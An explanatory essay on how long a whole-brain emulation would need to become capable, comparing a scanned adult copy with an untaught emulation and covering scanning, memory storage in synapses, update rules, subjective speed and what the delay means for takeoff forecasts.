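# How long a whole-brain emulation would take to become capable, and what that means for takeoff speed

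## The question and the terms it needs

A whole-brain emulation, or emulation for short, is a computer model of a whole brain, detailed enough to reproduce its thinking and behaviour. Nobody has built one of a human brain. People who study the future of machine intelligence care about emulation because it is a route to human-level machines that may not require understanding how intelligence works. Much of the discussion concerns when the first emulation will run. How long it would then take to become capable is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on what its makers copied.

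Suppose a laboratory switches on two emulations on the same day. The first is an adult copy, made by scanning the brain of a working engineer with the aim of keeping her memories and skills. The second is an untaught emulation, which has the general design of a human brain but nobody's memories or skills. How soon could each do a useful day's work? If the copying went well, the adult copy already knows the engineer's trade and mainly lacks working senses, a way to act, and a check that the model is running properly. The untaught emulation cannot read a drawing or follow a sentence, and may need something like a childhood first. If the engineer started work at 23 and the untaught emulation needs as much experience as she had, it is 23 years behind at the ordinary human pace. That figure comes from an invented example, and the true gap could be far smaller or somewhat larger.

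### From a brain to a program that runs

Brains work largely through neurons, cells that signal to one another in brief electrical pulses. Most of these signals pass between cells at synapses, junctions where a pulse in one neuron makes the next more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes them. Neuroscientists generally think that much of a person's memory is stored in those strengths and in which neurons connect to which.

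The fullest plan for copying all this is still *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The plan begins with a scan, a detailed record of the brain's physical structure. Technicians would preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into pieces that a microscope can handle, and image every piece. The thinnest nerve fibres can measure 50 nanometres across or less. In an informal poll, the experts invited to the workshop mostly agreed that a scan would need to resolve blocks of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, though nobody had measured what an emulation needs. Software would then trace the fibres from image to image, find the synapses, identify the types of cell, and put the results in a database.

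A brain scan is not enough to run an emulation, just as a circuit diagram of a radio is no use to someone who doesn't know what a transistor does. An emulation also needs a functional model, which is a set of equations for how each kind of neuron and synapse responds when a signal arrives. Sandberg and Bostrom use "local update rules" to mean all the rules that determine the brain's next state from its current one. A narrower sense is more useful for a question about learning, so here update rules are the rules by which experience changes neurons and the connections between them. If the engineer's copy had good equations for firing but none for these changes, it might answer a question sensibly but have no lasting memory of it.

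Whole-brain emulation is attractive because its makers would need to know what the brain's parts do, but not why the whole brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom present this as a hypothesis. It assumes what they call scale separation, which means that at some level of detail, the finer processes stop mattering to what the larger parts do. They accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. Most workshop participants placed the level between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside the cells. Two suspected that early emulations might have to include detail down to the states of protein complexes.

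They also distinguish an emulation from a simulation, and a footnote in the report makes the distinction exact. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I the inputs it receives and O(t) its outputs. One rule, f, turns each state into the next, and another, g, turns the state into behaviour:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A program with its own state X and its own rule F simulates the brain if, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No program could pass a strict version of this test, because brains are probably chaotic (even a circuit of three neurons can be), and tiny differences at the start grow until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore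 suggest a weaker test, in which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done.

This matters for learning because a program could match the engineer's conversation for an hour without containing anything that learns as she does. An emulation would reproduce the learning too, because f includes the way experience changes a brain.

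### Emulations, brain-like AI and trained models

Brain-like AI is software that uses the brain's learning methods without modelling its individual neurons. It differs from an emulation partly in degree. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a range from very close copying, which gives a whole-brain emulation, to borrowing a few key insights about brains, which might give an AI quite unlike a human. The guide also covers emulation projects that fall short, where a scan might yield a humanlike mind that is no particular person, or a program that resembles people at some tasks and is alien in other respects. So a laboratory could end up with an untaught or half-taught emulation without intending to.

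The large language models behind today's chatbots are networks of very simple units that engineers loosely call neurons. A training program adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units using enormous quantities of text and other data. Nobody scanned a brain to make these models, and brains probably learn by a different method. The months a company spends training such a model are therefore a poor guide to how long an emulated infant would take to learn to talk. Brain-like AI would be a closer comparison, though software that doesn't copy the brain's exact wiring might also avoid some of the brain's slowness.

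### Turing's child machine

The idea of raising a machine mind like a child is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing argued that human intelligence needs suitable education to reach its potential, and he explored teaching machines by reward and punishment. He suggested that the infant cortex is an "unorganized machine" that education organizes.

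The better-known version comes two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where Turing (1950) asks how anyone could program a computer to pass for a human in typed conversation. He first considers writing the adult mind by hand. He guesses that a good performance needs no more than about a billion binary digits of storage, and reports that he produces about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years might manage it, if they discarded nothing. Wanting a quicker method, he reasons that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so one might program a child's mind and then educate it.

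Turing assumes, "as a first approximation", that the work of teaching the machine would be "much the same as for the human child". He gives no evidence for this estimate, and he opens that part of the paper by admitting that he has no very convincing positive arguments for his views. The estimate is best read as a default assumption that a machine that learns as a child does needs about as much teaching as a child, until someone shows otherwise.

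Turing did not expect a good child machine at the first attempt. An experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. This would resemble evolution but go faster, because the experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause. The lessons would have to differ somewhat from a child's, since a machine without legs cannot go out and fill the coal scuttle. Turing thought this no great obstacle and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education can work wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He thought teaching by reward and punishment alone was limited, because the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so he also wanted to communicate with the machine in language. He had taught a small child machine a few things himself, but thought his methods too unorthodox for the experiment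 to count as a success.

Turing hoped that the infant brain was like a blank notebook, with so little mechanism that a programmer could easily write something similar. An untaught emulation does not depend on this hope, because it copies the brain's mechanism, however much there is. It would still need as much education as Turing's child.

### Subjective time and the speed factor

Turing also noticed that the parts of a 1950 computer comparable to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He treated this as a margin of safety that could absorb losses of speed elsewhere. Later writers used the same observation differently. Salamon (2011) points out that biological minds run at a fixed rate, while a software mind can think faster whenever faster hardware becomes available. If so, a software mind might go through the equivalent of a childhood in less calendar time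 than a human child needs.

Subjective time is time as the emulated brain experiences it. The speed factor is subjective time divided by calendar time, so at a factor of 5 the emulation lives five years in one calendar year. At that speed, the 23 years between the laboratory's two machines would shrink to 4.6 calendar years. The factor can also be less than 1. At 0.1, an emulation would need ten calendar years to live through one, but it could still qualify as an emulation because Sandberg and Bostrom's definition allows for a difference in speed.

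Which of these to expect depends on which part of the project is finished last. Salamon argues that if software is the bottleneck in AI, then by the time the software is ready there may be enough hardware to run it far faster than a human thinks. This argument applies to emulation only if scanning or the functional model is finished last. If the makers are instead waiting for a computer big enough to hold a finished model, the first emulation may run at human speed or slower. A high factor also speeds up only what happens inside the computer, so a conversation with a human teacher would still go at the teacher's pace.

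### Takeoff

A delay of 4.6 years is usually judged long or short by comparing it with takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly outdoes people in nearly every field. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a later instalment of the same discussion guide, Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely and does not rule out a slow one. His reasons concern how much effort goes into improving the machines and how hard they are to improve, which he calls recalcitrance.

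Writers define "fast", "moderate" and "slow" takeoff differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it happens over months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. Bostrom would call both a six-month and a five-year takeoff moderate, while they would call the first fast and the second slow. It is safer to give the length in months or years.

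Whether an emulation's 4.6-year education counts as part of the takeoff depends on when the takeoff is said to start. On its first day, an untaught emulation has at best the potential of a human adult and the abilities of a newborn. If takeoff starts at the first run, it includes the whole education and can't be over in a few days. If it starts when a machine can do an adult's work, the education comes before takeoff, and other people have those years to see what is coming. The delay is the same length either way, but a government planning its response would want to know which definition a forecaster was using.

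### What the estimate has to add up

The time from first run to useful work begins with start-up work, which is everything the makers must do before the emulation senses, acts and learns stably. Both of the laboratory's machines need this. The emulation must then acquire the missing learning, which is measured in years of subjective time. This might be close to nothing for a faithful copy of the engineer, and a childhood plus professional training for the untaught machine. Dividing those years by the speed at which learning runs gives the calendar time, except that faster running doesn't shorten any part that needs people or physical objects.

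The total time also depends on the number of attempts, which could matter more than the length of one upbringing. Turing warned against expecting a good child machine at the first attempt. Suppose the untaught emulation develops normally until a subjective age of 15 and then turns out to have a defect in its update rules that nobody could have seen earlier. At a speed factor of 5, the laboratory has lost three years. It could raise several emulations side by side instead of waiting for one to fail before starting the next, but it would have to pay for the computers. The adult copy is easier to check, because the original's colleagues can ask it about last month's drawings on the first afternoon.

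Forecasts of the first emulation leave all of this out. Sandberg and Bostrom say they are mainly concerned with when and how people will first achieve emulation, and they look for the earliest date at which scanning and computing would suffice at a given price. That date also depends on which of their levels of success is meant, since a model that shows only brain-like waking and sleeping reaches one of the lower levels. Earlier, Bostrom (1998) asked in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* when computers would match the brain's processing power and how people might create the software, and he made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. Hardware and software are both necessary, but an untaught emulation that had both would still have to learn.

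Forecasts of AI in general are similarly unclear about which event they date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organization RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap reflects definitions, framing and economic deployment, so it doesn't indicate how long an emulated childhood would last. But it shows how far apart two dates can be when both sound like the arrival of human-level machines. Someone who predicts the first emulation for 2060, for example, can't say whether it could do a day's work in 2060 or in 2070 until they have settled whether it is the engineer or the newborn.

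## Decide what has been copied: an adult's knowledge or only a brain able to learn

Sandberg and Bostrom list nine levels of success for a brain emulation project. Two of them correspond roughly to the adult copy (the engineer) and the untaught emulation (the newborn).

| Level | Name | What the project has at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a chosen size, with their properties |
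| 1b | Complete scan | A three-dimensional, high-resolution record of one brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, with an entry for each component |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or waking |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The behaviour and learning capacity of a human, but of no one in particular |
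| 5 | Individual brain emulation | The behaviour, memories and skills of one particular person |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person |

The rows up to the brain database are milestones and not yet emulations. Sandberg and Bostrom also set aside the last three rows, which they consider poorly understood and hard to test. Leaving out level 6a is unfortunate, because many forecasters most want to know when an emulation could hold down a job.

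The step from level 4 to level 5 is the important one for learning. A level 4 emulation produces "the full range of (human) species-typical emergent behavior and learning capacity", so it must be able to learn as people do, but it need not know anything in particular. A level 5 emulation produces "emergent activity characteristic of that of one particular (fully functioning) brain" and keeps "most memories and skills of the particular brain that was emulated". Because it only has to keep most of them, a copy of the engineer could forget her wedding and her first two jobs and still count as level 5. So could a copy that kept nearly everything except the mathematics, though it would be useless at work.

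It is hard to certify an emulation as Level 4. Speech is typical of humans, but an untaught emulation can't speak on its first day, so it fully meets the criterion only after someone has raised it.

Sandberg and Bostrom draw the levels as a hierarchy, which suggests that a project achieves general learning capacity before it reproduces one person's memories, but the order could be reversed. A frozen emulation, whose connections cannot change, might hold everything the engineer knew on the day of the scan but be unable to learn anything new. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, avoid this problem by rating separately how much of a personality a model reproduces and how long it can go on learning, from seconds to years. They leave aside whether a personality would survive the copying.

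### What each kind of machine knows on its first day

A copy of an adult starts with what the person knew on the day of the scan, minus anything the scan missed. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy that depends on such copies, who already have a trained worker's skills.

In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tim Tyler argues that engineers will build intelligent machines by other means long before anyone can copy a brain, but he concedes that a copy "has already been trained" and can skip a long education. He thinks this advantage is limited, because training is slow only for machines that control robots in the real world, and a machine that learns from the internet or in a virtual world can often do so at high speed. If that holds for an untaught emulation, copying an adult would save much less calendar time than the years the adult spent learning. But Tyler is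 writing about intelligent machines in general, and an emulated human brain might not be able to learn that fast.

Tyler also objects that hardware and software are muddled together in a brain, whereas programmers can move a program to a new computer because the program and the machine are separate. If he is right, nobody can extract the engineer's knowledge from her brain and load it into a generic one. The makers would have to copy the tissue that holds her knowledge closely enough to preserve that knowledge.

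An untaught emulation could come from the combined data of many brains. Two people who both know what a bridge is almost certainly don't store that knowledge in matching synapses. Averaging their brains would blur the knowledge but keep what human brains have in common, such as the types of cell in each region and how often one type connects to another. Zanichelli and colleagues describe similar early models of cortex in larger animals, in which software infers the connections instead of reading them all from a scan. By Sandberg and Bostrom's stricter usage, a whole brain made this way would be a simulation of the organism rather than an emulation, because it isn't based on any individual. Their level 4 would still include an emulation made from a scan of one person that was too coarse to preserve her memories.

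When first run, an averaged emulation would have at best a newborn's reflexes and instincts. But if the data came from adult donors, it would combine an adult brain's anatomy with no experience. No such brain occurs in nature, and nobody knows whether one would learn as readily as a baby does.

The makers could also grow a brain in simulation instead of scanning one. They would start with a model of an early embryo and apply the rules by which cells divide, specialize, move and connect. Sandberg and Bostrom touch on these rules when they discuss the new neurons that appear in some regions of the adult brain. A model of that process would have to track what each cell is turning into, what triggers the change, and the shape and mechanics of the surrounding tissue. They think an adult copy that only has to run faithfully for a few days could probably leave all this out, but a project that grows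 a brain from the beginning needs it for every cell.

Growing the brain would also take time. At a speed factor of 5, nine months of gestation would last 1.8 calendar months, before any teaching could start. Tyler argues that the large-scale structure of a brain comes mostly from small parts that organize themselves in interaction with the environment, so a simulated womb that supplied the wrong signals might damage the brain before its education began. If everything went well, the result would be a newborn that is not a copy of anyone and knows about as much as any other newborn.

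Brain-like AI may have the least knowledge, since it lacks even a baby's reflexes unless somebody adds them. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it might be a by-product of emulation research, and that this research could help AI if it led to an efficient simulation of the cortex's circuits and learning rules.

### Whether a scan contains what the person knew

The adult copy has its head start only if the makers can recover knowledge from dead tissue. The fruit fly is the easiest example of what that would involve. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) summarizes how flies learn to avoid a smell. Each smell activates a small set of neurons called Kenyon cells, which connect to output neurons that make the fly approach or avoid. If punishment comes together with the smell, dopamine weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to the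 approach neurons, and the smell loses its attraction. The fly's new knowledge is this set of weakened synapses, so someone who could measure them all might in principle recover it.

Storage in synapses is also the dominant view of memory in general, according to *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019). The paper reports that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence is still missing.

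An adult copy needs memory to lie in some stable structure that a scan can record. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for the synaptic theory, which doesn't strictly have to be right for the copy to work. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reviews several findings. In some operations, surgeons cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation. This can silence the brain's electrical activity, yet the patients' long-term memories survive, so those memories can't depend on continuous activity. Drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if given to an animal during or shortly after training, but have no effect on recall from six days on. In 2012, researchers tagged the neurons involved in a particular memory and later forced its recall by stimulating them with light. Others have since erased memories and created artificial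 ones.

Cold also complicates reading memories from a map of synapses. Dendritic spines are tiny outgrowths where a neuron receives many of its synapses. On mature neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, they disappear in the cold and reappear in the same places on rewarming. *A Functional Preservation Score for Auditing Connectome Operations* (2026) cites a 2006 study by von der Ohe and colleagues in which torpor, the cold, dormant state of hibernating animals, removed roughly 50 to 65% of synapses while memory survived. Perhaps the remaining synapses are enough, but if something else in the cells records where the missing ones belong, a scan that maps only synapses could miss part of the memory. A team that chilled a brain before fixing it chemically might also scan it with many of its synapses missing.

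A wiring diagram leaves out many details that help determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse clearly, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues they reveal little about which transmitter it releases, which receptors receive it, or how ion channels (the pores that let electric charge through the cell membrane) are distributed. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) points out that networks with identical wiring can produce different activity if their cells have different properties. Sandberg and Bostrom were unsure how much a synapse's geometry reveals about its strength. Some participants in their workshop thought a model would need the electrical properties of the cell membranes to capture an individual brain.

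The missing chemistry may be recoverable. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, while chemical labels still mark particular proteins. Nobody has yet mapped every synapse in a whole mammalian brain by this or any other method. The largest human sample mapped at that resolution is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

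In flies, researchers can already test how much behaviour comes from wiring alone. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the wiring diagram of one adult female into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons. Without any training, the network controlled a simulated body, connected to its senses and legs by two fixed rules. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources in arenas with obstacles, but only 18% when the researchers shuffled the connections while keeping each neuron's number of partners. A scan can evidently preserve a useful ability that nobody programmed. But any healthy fly can find its way to a smell, so the result supports the hope for level 4 more than for level 5.

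Models of this kind probably lose what the individual fly had learned. Both Asis and Minnick's team set each connection's strength by counting its synapses and weighting them equally. The flies that supplied the wiring were adults and had presumably learned about some smells. If that learning had weakened synapses without removing them, the counts would be unchanged and the model would contain no trace of it. A scan of an adult may therefore already have produced a model fly that has learned nothing about smells. An emulation of the engineer would likewise lose what she had learned if its makers recorded her connections but filled in typical strengths.

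These flies also can't learn anything new until someone adds rules for changing their connections. Asis let 18,674 connections between Kenyon cells and output neurons change, and wrote the rule by which dopamine weakens them. After 30 pairings of a smell with simulated punishment, the approach neurons' response to that smell fell from 11.3 spikes a second to 0.3, while their response to an unpunished smell changed little. The model then learned a second smell 85.5% as strongly as a fresh copy did, and kept 88% of what it had learned about the first. Asis is an independent researcher who worked with a single simulated brain and two trained smells, and some of the results depend on settings he chose by hand. Minnick's team, working from a different fly's wiring, also turned approach into avoidance by adding a similar rule. In both models, the wiring helped keep the learning specific to a smell.

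### What neuroscientists believe

No direct test has been done in a person, so expert opinion is a reasonable place to look next. Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, or who had abstracts at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Of the 273 engram researchers with working addresses, 33 replied, as did 279 of the 3,830 people in the conference group. Of these 312 participants, 230 finished the survey.

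Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that the structural basis of long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, as opposed to molecular or subcellular details. Only 45.6% agreed that anyone could, in theory, read at least one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a whole brain and its individual molecules. Another 32.1% disagreed. The two answers are compatible, because a person can think that synapses store memories and still doubt that a static snapshot is enough to interpret them. Almost half (46.5%) said that a reader would also need measurements of changing neural activity.

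The researchers then described a laboratory animal's brain, ideally preserved by chemical fixation followed by storage at very low temperature, and asked for probabilities.

| What might be possible in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
| An emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memory behaviour, using activity recordings from other members of its species | 40% |
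| The same, using recordings of that animal's own brain cells | 62% |

Emulating an animal's full memory behaviour requires far more from a preserved brain than decoding a few memories does, so it's strange that the first two medians are almost equal. Many respondents may have answered the simpler question of whether structure holds memory at all. The rise to 62% suggests that anyone copying an adult engineer should record as much of the engineer's brain activity as they can before the scan.

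Answers to the decoding question had two peaks, one near 10% and the other near 75%, so the median falls between two groups of respondents. These figures are not a forecast that 40% of a person's knowledge will be copied. The engram researchers gave a median of 30% and the conference group 50%, but there were so few engram researchers that the difference could be chance. Low response rates also weaken the results, and some participants called their own answers "wild speculation".

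The survey's median respondent also gave even odds of a first human emulation by about 2125. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the biological brain it copies, so 2125 is a forecast for the adult copy. An untaught emulation might come earlier because it doesn't have to match any individual.

### A copy that keeps skills but loses memories

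The first adult copies might fall between the two cases, with much but not all of what the person knew. The most recent memories are most at risk. Sandberg and Bostrom note that working memory may exist only as ongoing activity, which a scan of fixed tissue doesn't record, and that some short-lived chemical states may also be lost. They expect amnesia for the time closest to the scan. *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories*, a review of how memories last, describes new memories as easy to disrupt at first and gradually more stable. Together with the six-day result from the protein experiments, this hints that the lost memories might cover days rather than years. This evidence is weak, because a scan can't necessarily capture a memory that resists disruption in a living brain.

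Losing a week of memories would hardly matter, since the engineer's colleagues could tell her copy about it in an afternoon. Other losses would matter more. Psychologists distinguish declarative memory, which covers facts and events, from non-declarative memory, which covers skills. *NF-KappaB in Long-Term Memory and Structural Plasticity in the Adult Mammalian Brain* gives the examples of remembering a lecture, which is declarative, and riding a bicycle, which is non-declarative. An engineer needs both, because she has to know facts such as the strength of a grade of steel, and reading a drawing at a glance is partly a skill.

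How much the copy has to relearn therefore depends more on which memories it has lost than on how many. Suppose the engineer began her training at 18 and her job at 23. A copy that has forgotten every holiday and birthday but still has her language, mathematics and professional knowledge could start work almost at once. A copy that has kept her schooling but lost her professional knowledge needs up to five subjective years of training, or one calendar year at a speed factor of 5, plus any on-the-job experience the work requires. A copy that can walk and catch a ball but has lost language is nearly as far behind as the untaught emulation.

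Nobody knows how likely each of these cases is. A scan that blurred the strength of every synapse might damage skills and facts alike, while losing a block of tissue might damage mostly one or the other. The survey didn't distinguish between types of long-term memory, so it doesn't help estimate these odds. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that the spinal cord also learns. A copy made from the brain alone would therefore lose some of the original's control over her body, which would matter more to a dancer than to an engineer.

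### Telling a lost memory from failed recall

Suppose the copy can't name the supplier of a bolt that the engineer ordered every month. *Evolution of memory system-related genes*, another review, divides memory into encoding, storage and retrieval, and any of the three could have failed. The engineer may never have learned the name, the scan may have lost it, or the copy may have it but be unable to recall it. In the last case, the makers need to repair the model rather than teach it the name.

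To rule out the possibility that the engineer never knew what her copy can't recall, testers need a record of what was in her memory. They must make it before the scan, because the scanning methods that Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on destroy the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal such as a snail or an insect before the scan and checking whether its emulation keeps the trained responses. The engineer could memorize a different list of invented part numbers a year, a month, a week, a day and an hour before the scan, then take a test on all of them just before it. The oldest list on which the copy scores worse than she did would show how far back the amnesia reaches.

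Testers should invent the part numbers, because a machine can guess real facts. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Testers should therefore include some lists that the engineer never saw. She would occasionally have claimed to recognize one of those too, so the machine's error rate should be compared with hers.

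When the copy can't recall a list that the engineer knew, testers can look for traces of it by giving the first digits as a hint or asking the copy to pick the right number out of five. They can also teach the list again, and if the copy learns it much faster than a new list of the same length, part of the old memory has probably survived. Software allows other tests that no doctor could run on a patient. Testers can return the copy to the same saved state, change one setting, such as the level of a simulated brain chemical, and repeat the question. If they recorded which neurons were active when the engineer learned the list, they can stimulate those neurons in the copy, much as the 2012 experimenters did with light.

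Minnick and colleagues found a fault that shows why such checks are useful. When they used the fly's wiring exactly as scanned, each of two test smells activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, and the most active cells were almost the same for both. Even a perfectly copied memory of one smell would have been useless in that network, because the other smell would have triggered it too. The researchers got distinct responses by reducing the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength. Someone who watched only the simulated fly's behaviour might have concluded that its memories were gone, when the fault was in the cells that lead to them.

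Passing one of these tests is firmer evidence than failing it. If the copy produces an invented part number that only the engineer knew, the memory survived. If it fails, the testers may not have found the right repair, and eventually they will have to stop looking and teach the material again. They should stop within minutes for a supplier's name, but it could be worth searching for months to recover all her professional training, because teaching it again could take up to five subjective years.

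## Allow for the work of getting an emulation to run, sense and learn

Even a copy with all of the engineer's memories would be no use in its first minutes. Its makers would have to stabilize its activity, give it a body and senses, check that it behaves as she did, and tell it what has happened since the scan. Nobody has built a human emulation, so nobody has measured how long start-up takes. The available figures come from analogies with injured patients, from models of worms and flies, and in one case from a comment under a blog post.

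### Steady activity

A scan of preserved tissue records the brain's structure but not which neurons were firing, so the makers must choose the starting voltages and chemical levels. Sandberg and Bostrom think a brain can probably cope with this. People have recovered their abilities and identity after comas and near-drownings in water so cold that their brain activity stopped. But those people's cells and chemistry were largely intact, whereas an emulation starts from an approximation. If its inhibitory synapses, which make other neurons less likely to fire, are slightly too weak, activity could spread until most of the model fires at once, as in an epileptic seizure. If they are too strong, activity may die out.

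A sensible first goal is a rhythm that resembles deep sleep or waking. Reaching it may take many small adjustments, like the one Minnick's team made to a class of fly neurons. A human brain has far more cell types than a fly's, and several might need correcting at once.

The model also needs a substitute for the body's chemistry, since hormones, salt and blood sugar all affect the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to be fairly simple compared with modelling the neurons. They estimate that there are about 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change over seconds or longer.

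### A body to control and a world to sense

Sandberg and Bostrom describe an emulation as three linked programs. One simulates the brain, another simulates a body that carries out the brain's motor signals and sends sensations back, and the third simulates the surroundings. A robot can replace the simulated surroundings and most of the simulated body. A body is adequate if it gives the brain enough of the right information to function, and convincing if it feels like the original. The engineer's copy could check calculations with an adequate body even if she didn't enjoy having it.

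Simulating the body's mechanics is not a major obstacle. By 2008, a model of the human body with 200 bones and over 300 independent movements ran on an ordinary workstation. Game software supplies passable sights and sounds, and people can miss even a 20% change in an object's length if they aren't paying attention to it. Touch is more demanding, because realistic contact may need updating a thousand times a second. Taste also depends on smell and texture, so food may be harder to simulate convincingly than an office.

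An emulation needs working senses from the start. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 1966 study suggesting that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. Those days are presumably subjective, so they pass quickly in a fast emulation. If a team started the emulation on Friday evening at a speed factor of 5 and connected its eyes on Monday morning, the emulation would have spent about 12 subjective days without sight.

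The spinal cord could cause a longer delay, because a copy made from the brain alone would lack whatever the engineer's cord had learned about standing and stepping. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest attaching a generic cord, scanned once from somebody else, and letting the brain adapt to it. They think this might take subjective months, by analogy with rehabilitation after an injury, and the body would be essentially paralysed during that time. The makers could avoid most of this delay by scanning her spinal cord as well. It has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly a ten-thousandth of the brain's number, so the extra work would be negligible.

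### Whether a brain can do without its old body

The economist Arnold Kling (2008) doubted that anyone could build a brain emulator, because he thought a brain depends on all of its body's physical experiences. In his view, a true emulator would be able to replace his brain and direct his body to catch a baseball. He didn't see how it could do that without having lived in his body while he learned to catch.

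This objection is much stronger against an untaught emulation than against an adult copy. As one reader replied under the post, the patterns in a copy were once in the original body. Practice had already changed the brain, and an accurate scan would carry those changes over. Another reader, Christopher Rasch, pointed out that people who receive arm transplants can control their new limbs.

William Newman's reply also applies to an untaught emulation. He wasn't especially optimistic about emulating brains, but he wrote that an artificial brain that could learn to operate Kling's body, "given a year or two, would impress me plenty". He wasn't estimating how long the learning would take, but he was right that a need for practice doesn't make emulation impossible. Kling's objection therefore only points to a delay, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that new emulations may need time and effort to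 learn to use unfamiliar bodies. If the copy's robot has longer arms than the engineer had, for example, the copy will miss some catches until it adjusts.

### Update rules, from milliseconds to months

Practice can help an emulation only if its update rules work. Changes in a brain range from pulses lasting milliseconds to rewiring that takes days or months, and modellers understand the fast changes much better.

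| Timescale | What changes | What modellers have |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A neuron's voltage, and whether it fires | Well-tested equations, but no agreement on how much detail a whole brain needs |
| Tens of milliseconds to seconds | A synapse briefly weakens or strengthens after repeated use | Many working models, which need one to three extra numbers per synapse |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses change strength more lastingly | Rules that fit laboratory experiments but may not fit natural activity |
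| Hours to months | Dendritic spines come and go, and branches of neurons grow or retract | Few measurements, and a need to model each neuron's changing shape |

The millisecond changes are signalling rather than learning, but every slower change depends on them. Chemical messengers are a further complication because they act at several speeds. In the worm *C. elegans*, some of the small proteins called neuropeptides take effect within seconds and others over hours. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators, substances that adjust how neurons respond, and thought an emulation would very likely need undiscovered ones too.

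Slow changes are hard to measure because a researcher must observe the same synapses in the same living brain at the beginning and the end. Microscopes that can resolve synapses throughout a brain work only on dead tissue, so they can capture each brain's wiring only once. Researchers could compare the wiring of a trained animal with that of an untrained one, but they would have to distinguish the effects of training from the differences that exist between animals anyway. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ even among worms of the same age and sex.

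Researchers can record living brains for longer if they accept seeing less. One group recorded from flies continuously for up to 12 hours, but only from bright neurons near the surface. Another made a 30-second recording every five minutes for a week. Such long studies usually follow few neurons, and they measure activity rather than the strength of each synapse. Neurons grown in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but they don't sleep, eat or get frightened, and slow changes depend on gene activity, protein production, hormones and sleep. A rule that fits neurons in a dish could therefore fail in a whole brain, for example after a night of poor sleep.

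### What a frozen emulation could do

A laboratory may therefore have good equations for signalling years before it has good ones for learning. It could then run a frozen emulation, which might recognize a colleague, answer a question and follow an argument for as long as its ongoing activity held the earlier steps. If it included brief synaptic changes, its behaviour might stay plausible for seconds or minutes. An hour later it would have no memory of the conversation. Some people with severe amnesia have a similar limitation, but many can still learn new skills with practice, which a frozen emulation could not do.

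A frozen copy of the engineer might still be useful. The makers could start it from the same saved state each time, show it a short page of notes with any news it needed, and ask whether a beam looks strong enough. But it couldn't adapt to a generic spinal cord or a new robot hand, so the makers would have to fit the body to the brain. A frozen untaught emulation would have no such use, because it would remain a newborn however long it ran.

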